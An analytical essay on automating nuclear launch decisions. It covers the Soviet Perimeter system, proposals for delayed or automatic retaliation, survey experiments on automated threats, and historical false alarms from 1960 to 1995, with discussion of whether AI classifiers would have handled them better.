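The name "dead hand" comes from a Soviet system, officially called Perimeter, that was meant to make retaliation possible even if an American attack killed the Soviet leadership. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Colonel Valery Yarynich had the job of perfecting it, and the Soviet Union put it on combat duty in 1985.

The details come mostly from former insiders and later writers, who do not agree on everything. The sequence was roughly this:

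1. Soviet leaders switched the system on if they feared losing control of their nuclear forces.
2. Sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring light, radiation, air pressure and shaking of the ground.
3. If the readings indicated an attack, the system checked its communication links to the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If a link still worked, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders.
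5. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to officers on duty in a protected bunker.
6. Command missiles took off and broadcast launch codes by radio to the nuclear missiles that had survived.

The waiting time is an estimate from HFUnderground's wiki page *Dead Hand System*. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that three officers were in the bunker and that the surviving missiles would have launched even if their crews were dead. Blair (1993) describes an exercise of the system on 13 November 1984, in which the Soviets fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. American intelligence tracked both, and the exercise looked like an unremarkable test at the time.

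People therefore had a role both in switching the system on and in the bunker. Some accounts leave out the second role. Lowther and McGiffin's later article, for example, describes a launch that follows directly from the loss of contact with the leadership. But in *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call Perimeter "semi-autonomous" because a lower-level official received the authority to launch. This official would have been in the loop, but would have had little information besides the system's own readings and nobody to consult.

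Yarynich and another insider, Zheleznyakov, said Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, according to a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who received an alarming but uncertain report might want to launch at once, for fear of being killed before giving the order. With Perimeter switched on, that leader could wait, since retaliation would follow even if the report was true. This account fits the system's design, though it may be flattering because it comes from men who worked on it. It also explains how Perimeter could be useful while it was secret and so could not deter the Americans.

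On this account, Perimeter was partly a form of delayed retaliation. It needed evidence of actual explosions, so a faulty satellite reading could not set it off. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would respond to missiles still in flight, so it would retaliate sooner but lose Perimeter's main protection against a false alarm. They say it would go well beyond Perimeter because it would assess the incoming attack and select the response.

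### What an automatic system would see in a war

O'Brien objects to giving AI control over the launch, but he thinks it is useful for sorting intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts didn't connect them until January 1963.

O'Brien's main argument is that an automatic system might have to act on misleading or missing data. Before a war, an enemy has a strong incentive to feed American sensors misleading information. During a conventional war, it may attack satellites and communication links that also serve the nuclear forces. The system would then have to work out whether missing data meant a broken satellite, a conventional attack or the start of a nuclear one. In Go, by contrast, both players can see every piece on the board. O'Brien expects people to struggle with missing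 data too, but he sees no sign that a computer would do better.

Engineers could design the system to tolerate missing data, so that it did not react to every lost signal. O'Brien replies that such a system would be too slow to solve the problem of short warning times. This is a good objection to an automatic response on warning. It matters less for a system like Perimeter, which can wait for explosions, though a war could cut its links to leaders who are still alive and so remove one of its safeguards.

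O'Brien also thinks cheaper measures would keep people in command. The United States could add mobile command posts and back-up communications, or restore in-flight refuelling to the president's aircraft so it could stay in the air longer. It could also copy the British "letter of last resort". Each prime minister writes instructions to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, who open the letter only if they conclude that the government has been destroyed.

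The letter is much like Lowther and McGiffin's stored choices in that the leader deliberates early and the instructions can be followed after the leader dies. But the submarine commander reads it after the attack, with no deadline, and can look for signs that the country still exists. One letter also cannot cover thousands of situations, so it has to leave much to the commander's judgment. For anyone mainly worried about the president's death, it offers most of what a dead hand would, without needing a machine to recognise an attack.

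### Would people believe an automated threat?

Deterrence works only if the enemy believes the threat. A leader may threaten nuclear war and then back down because carrying out the threat would be suicidal, but a computer would not back down for that reason unless someone programmed it to take the consequences into account. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

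Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

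Each member of the public read only one of these two versions. The 117 members of Parliament (MPs) read both, in random order, because this makes a difference easier to detect in a small group. Some figures in the table come from an earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*.

| Effect of automation on | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
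|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (38.5% and 39.1%) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (26.3% and 28.2%) |

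The second survey dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. This made the two versions more alike, which may be why the effect on support for defying the threat became too uncertain to count as a finding.

The MPs' answers are puzzling, because automation made them more willing to back down but no more convinced that Russia would fire. Schwartz and Horowitz speculate that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse for retreating. Nine points in a sample of 117 is only ten or eleven people, so a repeat of the survey could produce a noticeably different figure.

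The experiment offers some support for an American dead hand, because if automation makes a threat more effective, such a system might discourage an attack on the United States. But the experiment tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first, in defence of a conquest. Such threats are hard to believe, so automation could make them much more credible. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack on one's own country is already much easier to believe, so automation might add little.

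Opponents of automatic retaliation can point out that the aggressor gained in the scenario. The public also thought an accidental launch more likely under automation, and this fear may be part of why the threat works. If both sides in a crisis gave up control over launching, neither could stop a nuclear exchange.

The survey also differs from a real crisis because its respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated system. A real government would be unlikely to show an enemy its computer code and would have a reason to bluff, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They think the claim might frighten an opponent who only partly believed it. They still advise NATO countries not to automate launches, and recommend forces that can survive a first strike, since a government confident that it can retaliate has less reason to automate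 retaliation.

### Winnefeld's delayed response

Delayed retaliation means holding back a nuclear response until the attack is confirmed, if necessary by the first explosions. Winnefeld calls his version "decide under attack". The president would order a response by submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles, but the forces would wait a few hours before carrying it out. The president would cancel the order if the alarm turned out to be false, but the response would go ahead if a real attack had killed the president.

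He begins with four possible outcomes, which depend on whether the attack is real and whether the president launches immediately. The last column shows how his option would change them.

| | President launches at once | President does nothing | President orders a delayed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is real | The United States retaliates | The United States may fail to retaliate | Surviving forces retaliate hours later, and a surviving president can change the plan |
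| The attack is not real | The United States starts a nuclear war by mistake | A close call | The president cancels the order |

A mistaken launch is worse than a failure to respond at once to a real attack, though Winnefeld treats both as disasters. A mistaken launch would start a nuclear war. In a real attack, launching at once would not stop the warheads already on their way. A country that waited would lose some of its missiles, the chance to destroy enemy weapons not yet fired, and perhaps its ability to retaliate at all.

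Let W be the loss from a mistaken launch and D the extra loss from waiting during a real attack. If the president thinks the attack is real with probability q, launching at once has an expected loss of (1 − q) × W, and waiting has an expected loss of q × D. Launching is better only if q is greater than W/(W + D). If W is nine times D, the president should be more than 90 per cent sure before launching. A reliable delayed response makes D smaller. If W is then 99 times D, the threshold rises to 99 per cent, which would be very hard to reach in a few minutes.

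Under Winnefeld's proposal, the president still has only minutes to give the order, since the next missile might kill him or her. But the order should be much easier to give, because it doesn't commit anyone to war if the alarm is false.

Winnefeld thinks the plan could go wrong in only one way, which he considers extremely unlikely. A false alarm and a presidential order would have to coincide with either the loss of the entire command system in peacetime or a president becoming incapacitated with no successor available. This seems too optimistic. The alarm might come during a conventional war that had already damaged communications, when officers would also be most likely to believe it.

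A strike could go ahead even if only one submarine missed the cancellation. If ten submarines had received the order, and each had an independent 99 per cent chance of receiving the cancellation, there would be almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one missed it. Commanders could greatly reduce this risk by repeating the message on several channels for hours. Requiring a second message before any submarine fired would be safer, but an enemy could then prevent retaliation by destroying the transmitters. Winnefeld says his plan would not be automatic, and people would carry out the launch. But a nuclear strike would still follow if the president said nothing, as it would with a person on the loop.

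### The objections to waiting

The most obvious drawback of delay is the loss of land-based missiles. Winnefeld accepts that a real first strike would probably destroy most of them. He would keep them anyway, both as insurance against a technical fault in the submarines' missiles or warheads and because they allow an immediate response when the president is certain. Replacing silos with mobile launchers would save more of them, but Lowther and McGiffin point out that this would require radically changing a modernisation programme they priced at $494 billion over ten years.

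Bombers can take off on warning and turn back, so the United States already has one weapon suited to delayed retaliation. Winnefeld doubts that bombers are enough, because they make up a small part of the force, the Air Force rarely keeps them on alert, and they might be destroyed or lose contact with their commanders.

The president's death is a harder problem. If a country simply waits for explosions, the first one might kill the only person with authority to respond. Winnefeld's advance order, the British letter and Perimeter all address this problem without requiring a launch on warning.

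Lowther and McGiffin list the deaths of many Americans among the drawbacks of absorbing a first strike. But these deaths would also occur under launch on warning, because retaliation does not shoot down incoming missiles. They are a reason not to delay retaliation only if a policy of waiting makes an attack more likely.

It might do so if an enemy expected the United States to lose its nerve during those hours. An attacker could destroy the silos but spare the cities, then threaten to strike the cities if the United States responded. A president who launched at once would never face that choice. But an enemy that assigned two warheads to each of about 400 silos would use 800 warheads and still face the submarines. Lowther and McGiffin themselves accept that a strong force that could retaliate after an attack could convince an enemy that striking first was not worth the risk. Winnefeld adds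 that enemies would have to know about the policy for this to work.

The choice between the policies depends on two probabilities that nobody can measure. Readiness to launch at once creates some risk each year of a war by mistake, while delay may add some risk each year of a deliberate attack. The added risk from delay is probably small as long as most American submarines can survive and receive orders, because an attacker would risk its own destruction in the hope that the United States would hesitate to retaliate. A state with a few missiles and no submarines at sea would have a much weaker case for waiting.

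### Giving leaders more time by limiting weapons

In the June 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Peter W. Singer says he thinks the shrinking time for decisions is a greater danger than AI with authority to launch. He doesn't expect political leaders to hand over the most important decision of their lives. American law also calls for keeping a person in the loop, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none that involved nuclear decisions. The study is limited evidence, since a government would probably keep such a project secret.

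Singer's argument about leaders' pride is stronger against an AI that chooses the response itself than against Lowther and McGiffin's plan, in which the president chooses every response beforehand. Soviet leaders were willing to hand over authority in case they died. A leader who fears a surprise attack might see a dead hand as a way to stay in control.

Singer is more persuasive about how short deadlines affect people. Leaders under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas proposed, which in the Cuban missile crisis would have meant an air strike. He therefore wants governments to prioritise regulating hypersonic weapons, which use AI-enabled navigation and control to steer around sensors and defences.

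A limit on hypersonic weapons would probably be easier to check than a ban on automated launches. Inspectors can count missiles, and satellites can observe flight tests, but Schwartz and Horowitz think a ban on automation might be impossible to verify. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in a 1987 treaty by giving up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including some that could have reached their targets within minutes. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

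A ban on gliders would restore some of the time between radar confirmation and impact, but it wouldn't address submarines near the coast or low-flying cruise missiles. Nobel laureates proposed broader measures in a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. They asked nuclear states to allow more time to judge whether information is reliable and whether to use force, and to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could adopt both measures without waiting for its enemies to agree, if it was confident it could still retaliate after an attack.

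## What stopped the false alarms

Delaying retaliation is worthwhile only if false alarms happen and a little more time tends to expose them. Both were true in the best-known cases between 1960 and 1995. The American officers who dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had a second source of data as well as their own judgment. Opponents of AI in launch decisions often present these cases as victories of human judgment over machines, which is only partly right.

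At the lowest level, warning officers deal with doubtful signals all the time. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conferences that American officers held from January 1979 to June 1980.

| Type of conference | Number in 18 months |
|---|---|
| Routine, about harmless sensor readings or changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
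| About a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment, which brings in senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack, which brings in the president | 0 |

Officers therefore considered a possible threat about every four days. The famous American cases of those years are among the few that went further.

### An echo from the moon

The United States opened its first radar site for detecting long-range missiles at Thule, in Greenland, on 1 October 1960. Later that month, the site reported a missile attack because its radar had picked up the moon.

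According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force asked in 1957 for a radar network that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Nobody seems to have planned for echoes from the moon. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the edge of Thule's range, about 4,600 kilometres away, takes 0.03 seconds, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. Because a radar keeps sending new pulses, a computer programmed only for nearby objects can match a very late echo to a recent pulse and place the object within range.

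The designers had planned to add tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms. But the Defense Department limited the budget, and construction of Thule's first tracking radar began only in October 1960.

The system was supposed to give between 15 and 37 minutes' warning of an attack. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser recounts that Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked where Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made it an unlikely time for him to attack the United States. The official record is much less detailed. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, gives the case one sentence and adds only that people quickly understood the report was false.

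### The simulated attack of November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern looked like an all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. More than 200 of the missiles had supposedly come from submarines, and the nearest of those might have landed within about 15 minutes.

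*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, gives the official account. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, so they began the procedure for a real one. But the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command centre also received data directly from some of the sensors. Within a minute, officers at both places noticed that this data did not match NORAD's. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines.

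Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told President Carter that a threat assessment conference had rejected the warning in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes after the test data appeared to assess that no attack was under way. By then ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

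Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. The memo may be more reliable because he wrote it the same month, but he also wanted to reassure the president.

According to the National Security Archive, the false attack data came from software that simulated an attack during a computer test, and it somehow reached the live display. The Archive calls the popular explanation, that someone loaded the wrong training tape, a distortion. NORAD's investigators tried for four months to reproduce the failure and could not. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

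### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In early summer 1980, a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, says the number quickly jumped to 200. Within two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to their planes to start the engines. The screen later showed 2,020 missiles. About twelve minutes after the alert began, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 and then 220 long-range missiles that had supposedly already landed.

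Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's own screen had shown no missiles, because its data came by another route.

The procedure continued after people had stopped believing the alarm. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Because of the conference, crews in the Pacific automatically prepared a flying command post for take-off, and the plane took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way.

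Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned, and bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers had installed a program after the first alarm to catch a repeat, but it missed this one.

One of the best-known stories about these alarms probably dates from June 1980. In his memoirs, Robert Gates, a later CIA director, describes a 3 a.m. call from Colonel William Odom to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Odom first reported about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blames exercise tapes, which would mean the call came in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June fault produced twos and zeros, which fits the figure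 of 2,200 but not 250.

### When the sensors had detected something

In November 1979 and June 1980, the officers could dismiss the warnings because the sensors themselves showed nothing. Checking the sensors does not expose a false alarm when a sensor has picked up something real and a person or computer has misread it.

According to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), on 3 October 1979 one of three radars on the American west coast reported "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was a spent rocket falling out of orbit. Odom was on the conference call and told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

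On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four real missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Early in a flight, a warning system can only estimate the area where the missile might land. For one of these missiles, that area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so officers called another threat assessment conference (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*).

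Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, faced a harder version of this problem in 1983. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, he was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites when the computer reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov did not believe the warning, and it was false. Sunlight reflecting off unusual clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors. Brookings estimates that real missiles would have exploded within perhaps 20 minutes.

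David Hoffman interviewed Petrov for *The Dead Hand* (2009), his history of the end of the Cold War arms race. Petrov doubted the alarm because it showed so few missiles and came from new satellites. Ground radar had not confirmed the attack either, but missiles from America would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon, so the lack of a signal was much weaker evidence of a false alarm than it had been for the American officers in 1979. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he was not sure.

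The last case came after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but by most accounts the notice never reached the radar crews. Early in its flight, the rocket looked to them like a submarine-launched American missile that could reach Moscow in about ten minutes. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. After a few minutes of tracking, Russian officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. No Russian documents comparable to the American ones are public, so it is hard to know how seriously anyone in Moscow took the warning.

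| Case | False signal | Minutes available | Who doubted it and why | How far it went | What mainly stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Moon echo taken for missiles | 15–37 | NORAD officers, reportedly because Khrushchev was in New York | At least to NORAD headquarters | Probably human judgment |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Simulated attack on live screens | About 15 for the nearest missiles | Officers at several command posts, because the sensors showed nothing | Threat assessment conference; fighters and a command plane took off | A second source of data |
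| NORAD, June 1980 | Random twos in test messages | About 15 for the nearest missiles | Officers at every command post, because the sensors showed nothing and the numbers made no sense | Threat assessment conference; bombers started engines | A second source of data, helped by human judgment |
| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Sunlight taken for five missiles | About 20 | Petrov, because five missiles were too few and the system was new | Up the military chain of command | Human judgment, with further checks above Petrov |
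| Russia, January 1995 | Research rocket taken for a submarine missile | About 10 | Russian officers, because the rocket flew away from Russia | President Yeltsin | A few more minutes of tracking |

Procedure has no row of its own, but it mattered in most of the incidents. American officers compared two sources because the system's designers had given them separate lines and trained them to look at both. Procedure was also why bomber crews twice started their engines. The Joint Chiefs changed that rule after June 1980, according to *3/6 June False Indications*, a Pentagon talking paper (Budura, 1980). The new rule told the Strategic Air Command to wait to start engines until NORAD had enough confidence in a warning or the sensors reported missiles.

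### What a trained system would have done

Brown's memo complicates Lin's claim that an AI combining all the sensor data would have been fooled in November 1979, because the simulated data appeared in NORAD's processed output while the direct lines from the satellites and radars showed nothing. An AI that received only the processed output would have failed as Lin expects, but one connected to the direct lines as well would have had the same evidence as the officers. Even a short program without machine learning could have compared the two sources and flagged the mismatch.

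Lin's argument is stronger for a more thorough exercise that fed simulated readings into every line, because comparing sensors would not reveal the mistake. An officer could still telephone a radar station, ask whether anybody was running a test, or wonder why the Soviet Union would attack on an ordinary night. Engineers could help an AI answer some of these questions by giving it the exercise schedule and recent intelligence reports. But they would have to anticipate the problem, and the schedule would not help with an unscheduled test.

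Ordinary software would have prevented the June alarms. A computer can calculate a short number from a message's contents and send it with the message. The receiving computer then repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the numbers don't match. NORAD added such a check afterwards, along with a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts. Congress's auditors judged the failures of both November 1979 and June 1980 preventable in GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). They were less hopeful about misread radar signals, because no one can build a system that covers every exception.

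The moon is one such exception. A program trained on missiles, meteors and the northern lights would have had no examples of a moon echo before October 1960, and might have confidently classified it as an attack. Once engineers knew about the problem, a program could easily check the moon's position, and would do so more reliably than people, especially late at night. The same is true of sunlight on clouds, if engineers have collected enough examples. The kind of software that now sorts real missile tracks from false ones might have rejected the signals Petrov saw, but only if its training data had included similar reflections.

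Petrov's case makes it harder to trust a machine's classification, because the Soviet system was already highly automated. Its designers were proud that computers, not people, decided whether a signal was a missile. The computer gave no indication that its classification was uncertain. An engineer could have added Petrov's rule that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, but an enemy who learned of the rule could attack with five. Petrov could treat the small number of missiles as one clue among several, and nobody outside could be sure how he would weigh it.

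AI might have helped most in 1995, when someone in the Russian government had a notice of the launch and someone else had an unexplained radar track. A program that searched official messages for the time and place of the track could have connected the two in seconds. But if the notice had been missing from its files, the program would have had only a radar track that looked like a submarine missile's.

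### Training on the doctrine of the day

Michael O'Hanlon, the defence analyst who wrote the Brookings commentary, also applies his argument about an AI trained on the official thinking of 1962 to the September 1983 alarm. He thinks an AI trained on the doctrine of 1983 might have started a nuclear war, because he believes that doctrine called for immediate retaliation.

His argument depends on the actual doctrine. Soviet planners designed their forces mainly to retaliate after surviving an attack. Their early-warning system could trigger a preliminary command that prepared the forces to launch, but the launch itself was supposed to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A system that followed this procedure would have waited too. In the American cases, a system that followed the rules would have checked the sensors for confirmation and found none.

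O'Hanlon's argument fits Able Archer better. In that exercise, held in November 1983 during a very tense year, NATO practised its procedures for using nuclear weapons. Crews put dummy warheads on aircraft. Soviet intelligence saw the preparations but could not tell that the warheads were fake, and Soviet forces prepared real ones in response, according to Brookings. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, realised what was happening and recommended that the United States not respond in kind.

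Both sides saw real preparations, not a possible missile, and had to guess the reason for them, so a second sensor could not have settled the matter. The Americans knew that their own exercise was harmless and could easily have assumed that the Soviets knew it too. O'Hanlon expects that an AI trained on standard procedure would have recommended at least a nuclear alert. This is plausible, because matching an enemy's alert was a normal precaution.

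Historians still disagree about how dangerous Able Archer was. A 1984 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not believe a conflict was imminent, but documents released later suggest that some of them feared one. Developers who tried to use the case as training data would therefore not know whether to label Perroots's advice as a narrow escape or as a sensible response to a minor scare.

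### How likely an alarm is to be real

To judge an alarm, people need both the sensor evidence and the prior probability, which is how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Slemon was trying to estimate that probability when he asked about Khrushchev.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack and detects 99 per cent of real attacks. On a quiet day, the prior probability of an attack is 1 in a million. A million quiet days would bring about 1,000 false alarms and one real attack, so an alarm would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real.

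If a severe crisis raised the prior probability of an attack to 1 in 1,000 per day, a million such days would include 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 990 of them and raise 999 false alarms on the other 999,000 days. An alarm would then be real about half the time, even though the system had not changed.

A second sensor, which works independently of the first, confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of false alarms. Of the 1,989 alarms in the crisis, it would confirm about 980 real ones and 10 false ones. About 99 per cent of the alarms it confirmed would therefore be real. If the second sensor found nothing, the chance of an attack would fall to about 1 per cent.

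| Chance that an attack is under way | Quiet day | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| After the first sensor's alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| If the second sensor also reports an attack | 9% | 99% |
| If the second sensor reports nothing | 0.001% | 1% |

With these numbers, the first alarm during a crisis would mean an even chance of a real attack, and waiting for the radar would make the president close to certain whether the attack was real. In Blair's timeline, that would still leave about two minutes before the deadline for an order. By the earlier calculation, if a mistaken launch would be nine times as bad as waiting during a real attack, the president should be more than 90 per cent sure before launching, which is far surer than the first alarm alone would justify.

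The second sensor is less useful if one fault can affect both, as a training tape that fed all the sensor lines would. If a shared fault caused one false alarm in ten, about 100 of the 999 false alarms in the crisis would appear on both sensors for that reason, and another 9 would because of the second sensor's own mistakes. An alarm that appeared on both would then be real about 90 per cent of the time, so the chance of being wrong would rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. If every fault affected both sensors, the second would add almost nothing, and after waiting, the president would still face a 50 per cent chance that the alarm was false.

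Shared faults do less harm when the second sensor finds nothing. With the same one-in-ten fault, the chance of an attack after a negative result would still be only about 1 per cent. The American officers were in this situation in 1979 and 1980. A negative result would be less reassuring if the enemy could blind the radar, because the attack itself might have caused it.

A trained system could interpret all the sensor evidence correctly and still give a badly misleading answer. Because there are no real attacks to learn from, engineers might train it on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events. It would then, in effect, learn a 50 per cent prior probability of attack. In the example above, it would report an attack with 99.9 per cent confidence on a quiet day when the true chance was 0.1 per cent. Engineers know how to correct for this, but someone has to estimate how likely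 an attack is that day, and there are no statistics from which to calculate it.

People have the same difficulty, and fear can push their estimates up. In September 1983 the Soviet Union had just shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board, and relations with the United States were terrible. An officer more anxious than Petrov might have thought an attack quite likely before the computer reported anything.

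### Safeguards or luck

Brown concluded after the November 1979 alarm that the warning system was fundamentally sound, because its separate lines of data and the people using them had corrected the error. Hart and Goldwater likewise wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980. But Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about false alerts, and GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

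Brown had become more worried by June 1980. He told Carter that the latest failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and that repeated false alarms must not cause people to ignore a real one. The officers had handled false data well, but Senators Hart and Goldwater doubted whether the officers could have recognised a real attack that began while they were still searching for the source of the errors.

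Scholars still argue about how close these incidents came to war. Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, reviewed the known close calls in a 2017 article in *The Washington Quarterly* and concluded that popular accounts exaggerate the danger. The American record gives him considerable support. Several conferences and the president's decision stood between a false signal and a launch, and none of the alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to a missile attack conference.

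Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, argues in "The Unbearable Lightness of Luck", also from 2017, that scholars and officials overestimate how well they can control nuclear crises. A good outcome is evidence of control only if it resulted from a safeguard that worked, rather than from a person who disobeyed or circumstances that nobody controlled. The direct sensor lines in 1979 were a deliberate safeguard, but it was chance that Khrushchev was in New York in October 1960 and that Petrov was on duty on the night of the 1983 alarm. Petrov later told the BBC that his colleagues had purely military training and that another officer would probably have reported an attack.

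The timing of the American alarms was also fortunate. Scott Sagan has argued that they could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. The missile launches of March 1980 came less than three months before the chip failed. If both had happened on the same night, the officers would have seen false numbers on their screens while their sensors detected real missiles. They could probably still have worked out what was happening, but it would have taken longer, and bombers would already have been preparing to take off.

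Tertrais and Pelopidas address partly different questions. Tertrais can point to the many steps that remained before a launch, while Pelopidas asks whether those steps would have stopped a mistaken launch under worse conditions. The known cases contain little evidence about that because the most serious American false alarms after 1962 happened outside major crises, when an attack was unlikely to begin with and officers had good reason to be sceptical.

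### How much Petrov mattered

Petrov's role is the most disputed. People who say he saved the world assume that Soviet leaders would have launched on a satellite warning alone. If the leaders were going to wait for explosions, a mistake by Petrov would not have been enough to start a war. The computer also sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically. Officers at the headquarters of the warning forces, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would have assessed it, and someone would very likely have noticed that radar never confirmed it.

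Blair, by contrast, believed that Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have chosen to retaliate if officers had told them an attack was under way. Frightened leaders might not have followed a plan to wait for explosions. The most defensible view is probably that Petrov removed one serious risk early, and that several further checks stood between his report and a launch. He did not know how those checks would turn out. The Russian side of the argument is also about publicity. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, notes that the story became popular in the Western media only in 1993, ten years after the event.

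### What the survivors could record

None of the five main cases ended in a launch. If each had the same chance of doing so, this record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent per alarm, according to the formula used earlier for crisis advisers. Including the 147 possible threats that Hart and Goldwater counted would make the rate look much lower, but most of those were far easier to dismiss.

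Survivorship bias makes the record still harder to interpret. If a false alarm had started a full-scale nuclear war, there might be no historians or archives left to record it, so people who study false alarms today would see an unbroken run of successes whether the safeguards were excellent or the world had been lucky. The details of each case are therefore better evidence of how reliable the safeguards were than the fact that it ended well. The direct lines from the sensors would probably have exposed the November 1979 error on most other nights too, but Slemon's reasoning would not have worked a month later, when Khrushchev was back in Moscow.

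The record also makes people look better than machines. The cases show machines making mistakes and people correcting them, partly because nobody hears about the false signals that computers reject by themselves. People also helped to cause some of the alarms, by running tests on equipment connected to the live system or by failing to pass on a notice about a rocket.

Much of the American record became public only because journalists heard about the alarms and Congress investigated. The public did not learn of a brief false warning on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012. In 1985 GAO reported that false events at NORAD had not stopped. Far less is available about the Soviet Union, which apparently had its own accident with training data in the 1970s, and almost nothing about false alarms in China, India, Pakistan or North Korea. Developers who wanted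 to train or test an AI on false alarms would therefore have examples mostly from the United States, which has unusually good sensors and is far enough from its main enemies to have time to check alarms.

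## How AI models and people handle crises without precedent

There has never been a war between two nuclear-armed states, so no AI has learned from one and no general or president has fought in one. In the early 1960s Alain Enthoven, a young economist at the Pentagon, argued with an Air Force general about plans for nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Enthoven told the general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general.

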